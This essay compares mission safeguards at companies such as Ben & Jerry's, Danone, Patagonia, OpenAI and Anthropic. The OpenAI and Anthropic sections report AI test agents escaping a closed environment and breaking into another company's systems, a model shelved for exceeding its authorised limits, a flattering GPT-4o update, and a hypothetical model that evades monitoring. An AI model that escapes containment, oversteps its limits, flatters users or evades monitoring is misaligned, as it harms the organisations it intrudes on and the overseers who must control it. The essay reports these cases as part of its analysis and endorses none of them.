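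The company's present conduct is hard to judge. Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who lists recent stands on immigration enforcement, refugees and voting rights, while Cohen maintains that the brand has shied away from criticising the government. Mirza's *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (2026) reports that the company has appointed three new independent directors with experience in fields such as civil rights and free speech. In Wells-Spackman's *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (2026), Cohen says that the company added them improperly and that the issue is whether it will still take stands that some people disagree with. That is a good test, because a stand that lost Magnum sales would be much better evidence that the mission still binds the company than a campaign that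 pleased most customers.

The dispute also involves money. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which received about $5 million a year from the company, joined the lawsuit after its funding stopped, although Magnum said it was still committed to funding the foundation, according to Marrow's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. By December 2026 the foundation was planning to close before the end of the year. *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* (Brady, 2026) reports that Magnum disputed the foundation's account. Sales were up 9% for the year to date, so the fight has not obviously hurt the business. The founders are exploring a plan for employee ownership of the company, but Magnum says it is not for sale, according to Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum*.

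### Etsy and Danone

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, had much weaker safeguards for its mission. It became a certified B Corporation in 2012 and listed on Nasdaq in 2015, and its directors answered to its shareholders. By May 2017 it was losing money, its shares were trading below their offering price, and a hedge fund that owned about 2% of the company was publicly demanding lower costs. The board replaced the chief executive, Chad Dickerson, that month, and the company soon cut about a fifth of its jobs.

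That November, Etsy said it would give up its certificate. To keep it, Etsy would have had to become a public benefit corporation, which it considered complicated and untested for a company already listed. The excuse was partly reasonable, since no listed company made the change until the software maker Veeva did in 2021. Still, a certificate is a weak safeguard if a company can drop it when renewal becomes inconvenient.

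The effect on Etsy's conduct was mixed. The new management closed the team responsible for its social and environmental work, but in 2019 the company began paying to offset the carbon emissions from deliveries. It raised its commission from 3.5% to 5% in 2018, which cost a seller with $10,000 of annual sales another $150 a year. But total sales on the site grew from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to $3.9 billion in 2018, so many sellers may have been better off. Etsy had also been making losses before the hedge fund arrived, and it could not have kept helping sellers if it had run out of money.

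Danone, the French food company, put its mission into its articles. In June 2020 more than 99% of the votes cast by shareholders supported making it an *entreprise à mission*, a French legal status for companies with stated social and environmental goals. Emmanuel Faber, then its chairman and chief executive, told shareholders they had toppled a statue of Milton Friedman, the economist who argued that a company's social responsibility is to increase its profits. A committee monitors progress toward the goals and an outside body checks that progress, but neither can appoint or dismiss the chief executive.

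Nine months later the board removed Faber. Two investment firms, Bluebell Capital and Artisan Partners, had campaigned for change after Danone's shares lagged behind those of Nestlé and Unilever. The pandemic had also hurt sales of bottled water, Faber's plan to cut up to 2,000 jobs had angered unions, and investors had the usual objections to one person holding both top posts. Many people took his removal as proof that investors would not tolerate a mission, but the mission may have mattered mainly because it gave critics something to blame for poor returns.

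Faber was the person most committed to Danone's mission, but the company kept its legal status and the wording of the mission after he left. The status did not prevent decisions that hurt suppliers. In August 2021 Danone's American organic milk brand told 89 farms in the northeast that it would end their contracts, citing transport costs among other reasons. Nobody knows whether Faber would have kept the contracts.

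### Patagonia

Yvon Chouinard, who founded the outdoor clothing company Patagonia, kept investors out of it. In September 2022 his family gave all the voting shares to a trust and all the other shares to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that spends its income on environmental causes. The company was worth about $3 billion and expected to pay the nonprofit around $100 million a year. Chouinard had considered taking Patagonia public, but thought that even well-meaning public companies were under too much pressure to make short-term gains.

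No hedge fund can now buy enough votes to change Patagonia's board. The family still guides the company, the trust and the nonprofit, as Fried and Reiter note, so the arrangement has not yet been tested without the people who designed it. The arrangement also leaves one commercial reward in place. The more jackets Patagonia sells, the more its nonprofit can spend on protecting the environment, although making clothes damages it. Trustees could come to treat growth as the goal, even though none of them would receive a dividend.

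### Companies owned by foundations

In northern Europe, foundations have controlled large companies for generations. In 2018 Steen Thomsen and co-authors compared Danish companies owned by foundations with those with other kinds of owner. The foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in investment, financing and employment.

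The comparison may overstate the benefits of foundation ownership, because a founder is more likely to leave a company to a foundation if it is already stable and profitable. Low debt could also explain some of the longer survival, regardless of ownership. Thomsen and his co-authors measured whether owners take a long view, but a company can take a long view and still pay little attention to people outside it.

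The drug maker Novo Nordisk is the best-known example. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns a little over a quarter of its shares but has about three-quarters of the votes. The foundation's purposes are to provide a stable basis for the company's business and research, to support medical research and diabetes hospitals, and to fund scientific, humanitarian and social causes. Fried and Reiter explain that the foundation provides stability largely by keeping control of the company, while its other purposes depend on dividends. More profit therefore means more money for the mission, and the other shareholders benefit too.

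The Novo Nordisk Foundation behaves like an owner that cares about profit. In 2025, after Novo Nordisk had lost ground in weight-loss drugs and its shares had fallen steeply, the company's chair and six other directors left because they disagreed with the foundation about how much of the board to replace. Mission and profit seldom clash, partly because of how the founders defined the mission. High drug prices serve that mission by bringing in money for research, even if some patients cannot afford the drugs. If the mission were to treat as many patients as possible, it would clash with profit far more often.

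A trust that supports a school for poor children controls Hershey, the American chocolate maker. In 2002 the trustees proposed selling their controlling stake, and the share price jumped by about 25%. Pennsylvania's attorney general opposed the sale because he wanted to protect the local community, not the school, and the trustees gave up. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that blocking the sale had cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. That loss came from the attorney general's intervention rather than from the trust's charitable purpose.

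### Removal, capital and cost

The table compares the cases by the pressures on their safeguards.

| Company | Who could remove the directors | Investors expecting a return | Cost of the mission to owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's | The independent directors, until Magnum changed the rules | Yes, through the parent company | Apparently modest until 2021, then much higher |
| Etsy | Shareholders | Yes | Extra spending while the company was losing money |
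| Danone | Shareholders | Yes | Disputed |
| Patagonia | The trust | None | High, but the owners exist to pay it |
| Novo Nordisk | The foundation, for most seats | Yes, with a minority of votes | Low |

The Ben & Jerry's directors had far more formal protection than Etsy's or Danone's, but they lost their seats too. Their protection depended on rules that Magnum was able to change, whether or not the courts eventually decide it had the right. The owner also controlled the staff, the budget and the website. The strength of a safeguard therefore depends on whether its guardians can pay for a lawyer, bring a claim and keep their seats until the court rules.

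Outside capital seems to matter because of the votes and expectations that come with it. Etsy was not trying to raise money in 2017, but it had already sold shares to people who wanted a return. Novo Nordisk's investors also want a return, but they can't outvote the foundation. Patagonia avoided the problem because it was profitable and didn't need investors, but a young company that must raise billions to compete can't do the same.

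These comparisons are hard to interpret because some missions cost investors more than others. Novo Nordisk's structure has lasted, but its mission rarely requires investors to give anything up. If the company had to sell medicines at a loss, other shareholders would scrutinise the foundation's votes much more closely. The structure's stability is evidence that foundations can own companies for a long time, but not that they can make investors accept a large sacrifice.

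Fried and Reiter know of only three companies where guardians can override investors and the mission sharply conflicts with profit. At two of them, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, investors had no power to remove the guardians, and both had a crisis. Even if only one in three such arrangements failed, there would be about an 11% chance that the first two both did. The count is small partly because the definition excludes Novo Nordisk and Hershey, whose missions fit with profit, and Patagonia, which has no investors. Excluding them is reasonable for an argument about investors, but it removes the best-known cases in which a controlling body avoided conflict.

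The cases also differ in too many ways for us to isolate one cause. Etsy and Danone had shareholders who could replace the board and also had disappointing returns, so we cannot tell whether either company would have kept its leader if its shares had been rising. A fairer test would follow every company that adopted a given safeguard in the same year, including those that never made the news. It would also have to run for a long time, since the Ben & Jerry's agreement lasted more than 20 years before its public collapse, and Patagonia's trust was only four years old in 2026.

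## The documentary record of OpenAI

OpenAI develops ChatGPT. Unlike Patagonia, it needed investors, because building its models costs billions of dollars a year. It has changed its legal structure twice to attract their money. Its announcements, tax filings, agreements with two states and testimony at a trial show what it promised at each stage and what it needed at the time.

### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

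Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2015) described its research as "free from financial obligations" and reported that donors had committed $1 billion. It later reported receiving far less, with under $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors.

In early 2018 Musk proposed that he should control OpenAI himself. He suggested either making it part of his car company, Tesla, or creating a for-profit arm in which he would own most of the shares. The other founders refused, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), and he left the board. That April, OpenAI published a Charter that defined its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of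 humanity. OpenAI also made an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. But the Charter also anticipated a need for "substantial resources" and a position at the cutting edge, so raising money was part of the strategy before OpenAI had any investors.

In March 2019, OpenAI said it would need billions of dollars for computing power and skilled staff, and set up a company in which investors and employees could earn a limited return (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in. Anything above the limits would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. Investors and employees signed agreements that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake. The company had about 100 staff and planned to concentrate on research, "not commercial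 products".

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its control to dismiss Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, its largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many were also about to sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale at risk. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

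A law firm that investigated the chief executive's dismissal for the new board blamed a breakdown in trust and found no dispute over safety or the pace of development, so the conflict was not simply between mission and profit. Fried and Reiter count the dismissal among their cases of guardians who do too much, though it also illustrates resource dependence. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but if the employees had followed him to Microsoft, the board would have controlled a company with almost no staff.

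Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in late 2024 would have turned into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company with no limit on investors' returns. That December, OpenAI announced a plan to do so, under which the nonprofit would own shares in the company but no longer control it. Because the condition came before the plan, this is the clearest evidence in the record that money changed OpenAI's structure.

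Critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, to intervene. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a coalition opposed to the plan, argued that nonprofit control was so important to OpenAI's charitable purpose that giving it up would be unlawful. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. But in a letter to California's attorney general that month, OpenAI (2025) maintained that it had always complied with the law and that many of its critics' arguments collapsed "under a fair account of the facts".

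The nonprofit kept control of OpenAI, and investors still put in another $122 billion in early 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT owner OpenAI may delay IPO until 2027 on tech stock volatility* (2026). This seriously weakens the argument that OpenAI had to end nonprofit control to raise capital. It doesn't show that OpenAI could have raised the money while keeping its limits on investors' returns, because OpenAI had removed those limits.

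The company became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, on 28 October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of the shares, Microsoft 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The foundation gave up its claim on extraordinary profits, but it still appoints every director, so Gioino confuses ownership with votes in writing that it "ceded 74% control".

Suppose the old rules capped the total payout to investors and staff at $1 trillion. If the company were worth $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under those rules, but its 26% stake would now give it $260 billion. If the company were worth $50 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $49 trillion, but would now get $13 trillion, plus the value of a right to extra shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The nonprofit gets more under the new terms in the more likely case and much less in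 the extreme case, which the cap was designed for.

### The agreements with California and Delaware

Both attorneys general attached conditions to the restructuring. The most important condition in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues.

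Suppose OpenAI could delay a model by two months to finish safety tests, at a cost of $3 billion in sales. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh shareholders' share of that money against the risk to the public, but OpenAI's directors are not allowed to. They could still oppose the delay for reasons based on the mission, by arguing that the money would have paid for safety research or that a less careful rival would take the lead. A director who cared only about the share price could give the same reasons, and someone reading the minutes could not tell which motive was behind them.

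The duty also depends on which decisions count as safety issues, and OpenAI has not published its interpretation. Releasing a new model presumably counts. It is less obvious whether the size of the safety teams or advertising in ChatGPT does.

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if the company's own rules would allow the release. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not sit on that board. Within a year, at least one director besides the chair had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. The company must also give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission.

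Enforcement is stronger for OpenAI than for an ordinary public benefit corporation, whose intended beneficiaries cannot sue. The attorneys general act for the public, and disputes over the California agreement go to a court in San Francisco. A weakness of the agreement is that the nonprofit's board can give up its controlling shares. The board must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to any amendment that removes the nonprofit's right to appoint directors, but most of its members also sit on the company's board.

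### Compliance after one year

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed 20 of OpenAI's commitments. It rated OpenAI compliant with five and "presumed compliant" with another eight, often because nothing public suggested a breach. It rated OpenAI potentially noncompliant with three: considering only the mission on safety issues, giving the nonprofit enough resources, and having a majority of independent directors. It judged one commitment partly met, one uncertain, and two not yet due.

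The best evidence that the safeguards work is testimony from Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. He told a court in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays to model releases and had caused others by asking for more information, and that nobody had objected. This shows that the committee does more than approve whatever comes to it. But the public doesn't know how long the delays were or what OpenAI gave up by agreeing to them, so they may have been easy to grant.

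The committee's members are part-time, and the coalition found no sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". This leaves out the nonprofit's duty to oversee the researchers, though it reasonably describes where they work. The foundation's grants are also small relative to its wealth. It planned to spend at least $1 billion over a year from March 2026, when its stake was worth close to $200 billion.

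On 9 September OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher and former employee, to the nonprofit's board but not the company's. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), by critics of the company, accepts that this met the requirement for a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, but calls the appointment last-minute, although the deadline was nearly seven weeks away. Its complaint about the other directors is more serious, because nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Two who joined both boards in July run companies that buy enough from OpenAI to be featured on its website.

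The *OpenAI Report Card* also cites court filings that put Altman's personal stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. These stakes could influence OpenAI's choice of suppliers. Under the agreement, interests like these are a reason to question a director's independence, though they don't show that Altman would favour profit over safety.

The duty to consider only the mission is the hardest commitment to check. In July 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI escaped a closed environment and broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible. Not For Private Gain argues that staff had seen warning signs for weeks and that OpenAI was not using the monitoring it had publicly recommended. That looks like carelessness, and perhaps haste, but nobody could show a breach of this duty without knowing whether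 directors took part in the decisions and what they considered. Models from Anthropic and Meta had also got into other organisations' systems, so OpenAI's structure alone can't explain such incidents. California's attorney general is investigating.

### The wording of the mission

American nonprofits state their mission in an annual tax filing. OpenAI's nine filings contain six versions:

| Year covered | Main wording |
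|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Benefit "humanity as a whole", "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; help the world build safe AI; share plans openly |
| 2018–2019 | The same, without the promise to share plans openly |
| 2020 | The same, without "as a whole" |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity, still "unconstrained"; develop and responsibly deploy safe AI |
| 2022–2023 | The same, except that the AI "safely benefits humanity" |
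| 2024 | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

The last version appeared in November 2025, and most of the criticism concerned the missing word "safely". Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University who first noticed the change, reads it as a sign that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of safety. He also argues that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for something the mission doesn't mention. OpenAI says it rephrased the mission to serve the same goal of benefiting humanity, which it planned to achieve mainly by trying to build safe AGI.

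The history of the wording partly supports OpenAI. Gioino reports that "safely" was in every earlier filing, but her own transcriptions show it only in those for 2022 and 2023. Filings before 2022 referred to "safe" AI. The short wording is also much older than the restructuring. The 2018 Charter stated the mission in almost the same words, adding that OpenAI would try to build safe and beneficial AGI itself. The agreements with the states now give the directors an explicit duty on safety, which is more useful to a regulator than the word "safely" in a tax return.

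OpenAI also removed the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" from its filing for 2024, which is a more telling change. The phrase was already doubtful, because OpenAI had taken investors' money since 2019 and sold access to its models since 2020, years before it changed the wording.

OpenAI dropped its promise to share plans openly from its tax filings in 2018, while it was still publishing most of its research. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld details of how it had built the model, citing competition and safety. OpenAI had already said in its Charter that it expected to publish less for safety reasons, so competition was the only new reason.

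OpenAI has also altered its account of its founding. Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) both quote the December 2015 wording, which said AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely" and ends at "as possible". Somebody may have been tidying an awkward phrase, but historians can't rely on the website for the original wording.

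In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles. Euronews (2026) found that they gave AGI much less prominence than the Charter had, although both keep the mission of benefiting all of humanity. The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, including the promise to stop competing with another project and assist it instead. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that it still considers itself bound by that promise. A public answer would be informative because a rival close to AGI is no longer a remote possibility.

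### User approval and advertising

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users and agree with them even when they had bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published an explanation. Developers train these models partly by scoring their answers and reinforcing those that score well. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it concluded that this had weakened the effect of the main score, which had limited the flattery.

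Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But users who tried the update in a trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, so it released the update. It later called this the wrong decision. The episode fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory well, since approval is easier to measure than honesty. An organisation without a profit motive could have made the same decision, because ratings are also a sensible way to find out whether answers are useful. The update also didn't last long enough to count as drift. But OpenAI did let popularity outweigh its testers' doubts, and it can expect to face the same choice whenever users prefer a worse answer.

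Advertising is a more lasting change. In 2024 Altman called it a last resort for OpenAI's business. In January 2026 OpenAI said it would test advertisements in the free and cheapest paid versions of ChatGPT, and promised that they would not influence the answers. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reports that by early December advertising was bringing in $3 billion a year and OpenAI planned to extend it.

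OpenAI can defend advertising under its mission, because it funds access for people who can't afford a subscription. But advertising also gives the company an incentive to keep users talking for longer, which a model may do by flattering them. That incentive is still modest, because advertising was only about 6% of OpenAI's annualised revenue of $50 billion. If OpenAI began to train its models to lengthen conversations, or let advertisers affect answers, that would be much stronger evidence of drift than selling advertisements.

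### Promises about safety

In July 2023, OpenAI made its most measurable safety promise. It pledged to devote, over the next four years, a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Having led the team, he was hardly neutral, but he knew better than most what it had requested and been refused.

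The *OpenAI Report Card* counts four safety-related teams that OpenAI has dissolved in about two years. Dissolving a team doesn't necessarily end its work, since its researchers may continue it elsewhere in the company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the documented time its researchers spent on safety and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) rose by 77% between January and September 2026. This was the largest absolute increase of any major research area. The figure comes from OpenAI's own records. Growth sped up markedly after the July incident, so the figure is better evidence of how OpenAI responded to a crisis than of how it behaved in the years before.

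OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to develop further or release. The rules called for a review at least once a year. They specified no safeguards for Critical, the highest level of risk, but required an update before any model reached it. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated its Astra model Critical for its ability to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025. It required stronger safeguards for Astra, but was working them out as it went along, which the framework was supposed to prevent.

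In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework, separate from its Preparedness Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law and with European rules. Not For Private Gain points out that the newer framework is narrower. For example, it says that OpenAI "may" seek outside input on its tests, and it mostly leaves out models used only internally. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer framework. A company has a reason to promise less when breaking a promise can cost it money, even if its staff care about safety as much as before.

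### The pauses of 2026

After the July incident OpenAI paused part of its training. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, but in September it again stopped training and testing its most capable models to work on safety and security. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI says this put it at a real disadvantage to competitors. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI was also shelving the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

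These decisions are the best evidence that the mission still constrains OpenAI. It was trying to raise at least $30 billion that month and had fallen behind Anthropic in selling tools for programmers, so a new model would have been especially valuable. At the end of November its annualised revenue was roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast. People familiar with the matter mainly blamed the disappointing debut of a later model, GPT-6.2. Some of the shortfall could also have come from the product OpenAI didn't release, but the public evidence isn't enough to separate the two effects.

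Self-interest could explain the pauses as well. California and the Federal Trade Commission were investigating, and another serious incident might have harmed OpenAI far more than losing a few weeks of training. A pause with no recent scandal, while a rival pressed ahead, would be stronger evidence of its priorities. The shelved release comes closer to that standard than the earlier pauses, because OpenAI held back a particular product over its own test results.

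On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four independent research organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. It has also asked for shared limits on AI development, arguing that cautious developers shouldn't have to fall behind careless ones. Shared limits would reduce the conflict between OpenAI's mission and its income. But OpenAI would give up less under them than by acting alone, so asking for them is weaker evidence of commitment than the pauses.

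### Musk's lawsuit and the need for capital

In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of "stealing a charity". The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. On 18 May the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026) explains that the court therefore never fully examined whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments. Musk said he would appeal. He owns a competing AI company and had once proposed a for-profit OpenAI under his own control, so he cannot have been objecting only to profit.

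OpenAI's lawyers argued that it had never promised to remain purely a nonprofit and that advanced AI requires vast sums of money. The second point is hard to dispute. Donors gave about $135 million in the early years, and OpenAI's audited accounts show a net loss of $38.5 billion for 2025, on revenue of about $13 billion, according to Financial Express's *OpenAI to delay IPO until 2027* (2026). A nonprofit funded only by donations would probably have become a small research group with little influence over how others built AGI.

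But the same argument can justify almost anything that brings in money. If the mission requires being at the frontier, and the frontier requires more money every year, then every new source of income counts as serving the mission. Goal displacement could happen this way without anyone at OpenAI noticing. OpenAI would make the argument more credible by stating in advance which income it would refuse, or what would persuade it to stop racing. The Charter's promise to assist another project is one such commitment, though nobody has yet seen OpenAI act on it. OpenAI went further in its November 2026 essay, writing that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control.

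Whether OpenAI has drifted depends, as with the March of Dimes, on how one states its original purpose. If the purpose was to do research free of financial pressure, with results that everyone could use, OpenAI has drifted from it. If it was to make AGI benefit humanity, present evidence cannot show whether OpenAI has drifted, because the benefits and most of the harms have yet to come. The founders connected the two purposes, writing in 2015 that freedom from financial obligations would help them focus on "a positive human impact". By that reasoning, OpenAI should find it harder to keep that focus now that it has such obligations.

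### The delayed share listing

In June 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). It had not chosen a date, and said some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. In September Altman ruled out listing in 2026, citing work on safety as one reason, according to Business Today's *2026 public debut* (2026).

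OpenAI's delay in going public is poor evidence of a sacrifice for the mission, because the company already had commercial reasons to wait. The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026) summarises a New York Times report from June, before the July incident, that OpenAI was leaning toward listing in 2027. Its advisers were worried about volatile technology shares, and Altman refused to list at a valuation below $1 trillion. Safety may have become a further reason by September, but the delay was likely anyway.

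By December OpenAI was planning to go public in the first half of 2027. Investors had shown less interest than it expected, so it had cut its latest fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion and its target valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It has committed to spending about $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade, which is 15 years of revenue at November's rate. OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, so it isn't about to run out of money, but it needs much higher sales or more investors to meet those commitments.

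The nonprofit could keep control of OpenAI after a stock market listing. Under the California agreement, the company generally needs the nonprofit's written approval to create new shares that carry a vote on directors, but it could sell the public shares that don't carry one. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit and the safety committee will keep their powers after a listing. Even if they do, the staff's wealth and the cost of raising money will depend on a share price that changes every day, and the nonprofit's votes can't prevent that.

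## The documentary record of Anthropic

Several OpenAI employees left in late 2020 to start Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, the founders claimed to care even more about safety than OpenAI did, and they knew the weaknesses of OpenAI's board structure. They set up Anthropic as a for-profit public benefit corporation, so they had no charity to convert when they needed investors. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, before OpenAI.

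The wording of Anthropic's purpose has hardly changed. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) gives the purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long term. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, uses almost the same words. These documents show no drift in stated purpose like that in OpenAI's tax filings. But the purpose is so broad that an AI company could do almost anything without contradicting it, so any drift would have to appear in Anthropic's conduct or in its more specific promises about safety.

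### The trust and the five classes of share

Whoever elects the directors of a public benefit corporation can choose people who favour profit or people who favour the mission. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023 to influence that choice. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors to have the right incentives when its decisions would affect people far beyond the company. The trust is designed to have five trustees, who have no financial interest in Anthropic and elect their own successors.

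The trust gained power slowly. In December 2023 it elected one of five directors. Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that its appointees became a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, when it chose Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis. But in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) counted only three trust appointees among six sitting directors on 7 October, because one of the trust's four seats was vacant. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

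For the listing, Anthropic divided its shares into five classes:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes a majority of directors, with limits | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain matters only | No |
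| N | Business partners | Generally none | Yes |

General votes include elections for the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The founders' power in these votes is far greater than their financial stake. Amodei owned about 2% of the company before the listing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists holdings for the seven founders totalling about 1.7 billion shares, roughly an eighth of the company.

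Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority normally decides. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that if the founders cannot form a majority, the Class F votes generally follow those of Class A holders. A split among the founders would therefore give the investors the founders' power. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the share without paying for it.

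The trust would keep its right to appoint directors after that. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so a hostile investor could not replace all the elected directors at once.

It is less clear who can end the trust. Fortune (2026) reports that Fried and Reiter, writing before the listing, preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because a supermajority of investors could terminate it. The blogger loops found no such power in the company's charter and concluded it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier critique, points out that such an agreement could easily leave trustees with little practical power, even unintentionally. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026)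 concludes that the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

### Who would win a dispute over safety

Suppose Anthropic has a new model ready and one test suggests that the model sometimes evades monitoring. Fixing the problem would take three months and cost $5 billion in sales.

The founders can wait even if the investors don't want to. Investors cannot outvote the Class F share, and they would probably lose a lawsuit because the law gives a public benefit corporation's directors so much freedom. They can only put real pressure on the founders by selling their shares, which would reduce employees' wealth and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money.

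The trust is much weaker if it wants to wait and the founders don't. It can't order a delay and would have to work through the board. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press story, explains that the trust directly elects three of the seven directors and shareholders elect another three, which in practice gives the founders the deciding vote. The trust nominates the seventh, but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control. Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, sits on the committee.

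The trust could replace its own three directors with people who favoured the delay, but it would still need the seventh director's vote. If that director agreed, the board could order the delay or dismiss Amodei. The founders could then ask the employees to help them overrule the trust.

| Wants to wait | Wants to release | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Founders and trust | Investors | Anthropic waits |
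| Founders | Trust and investors | Anthropic probably waits, unless the seventh director sides with the trust |
| Trust | Founders and investors | Anthropic probably releases the model, unless the seventh director sides with the trust and the employees don't overrule it |
| Trust and investors | Founders | The same, because the investors add no votes unless the founders are divided |

Employees could be a strong safeguard against mission drift or a weak one. Many joined for the mission and might not vote for a founder who abandoned it. But employees often own shares too, and they may trust a chief executive they know over trustees they have never met. OpenAI's staff backed their chief executive in 2023 by threatening to leave, while Anthropic's employees would have a formal vote.

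The structure therefore protects the mission from investors much better than from the founders. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the trust may be unable to remove a majority of the board. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. That description may be unfair to some trustees, but a well-run board can still miss a technical danger.

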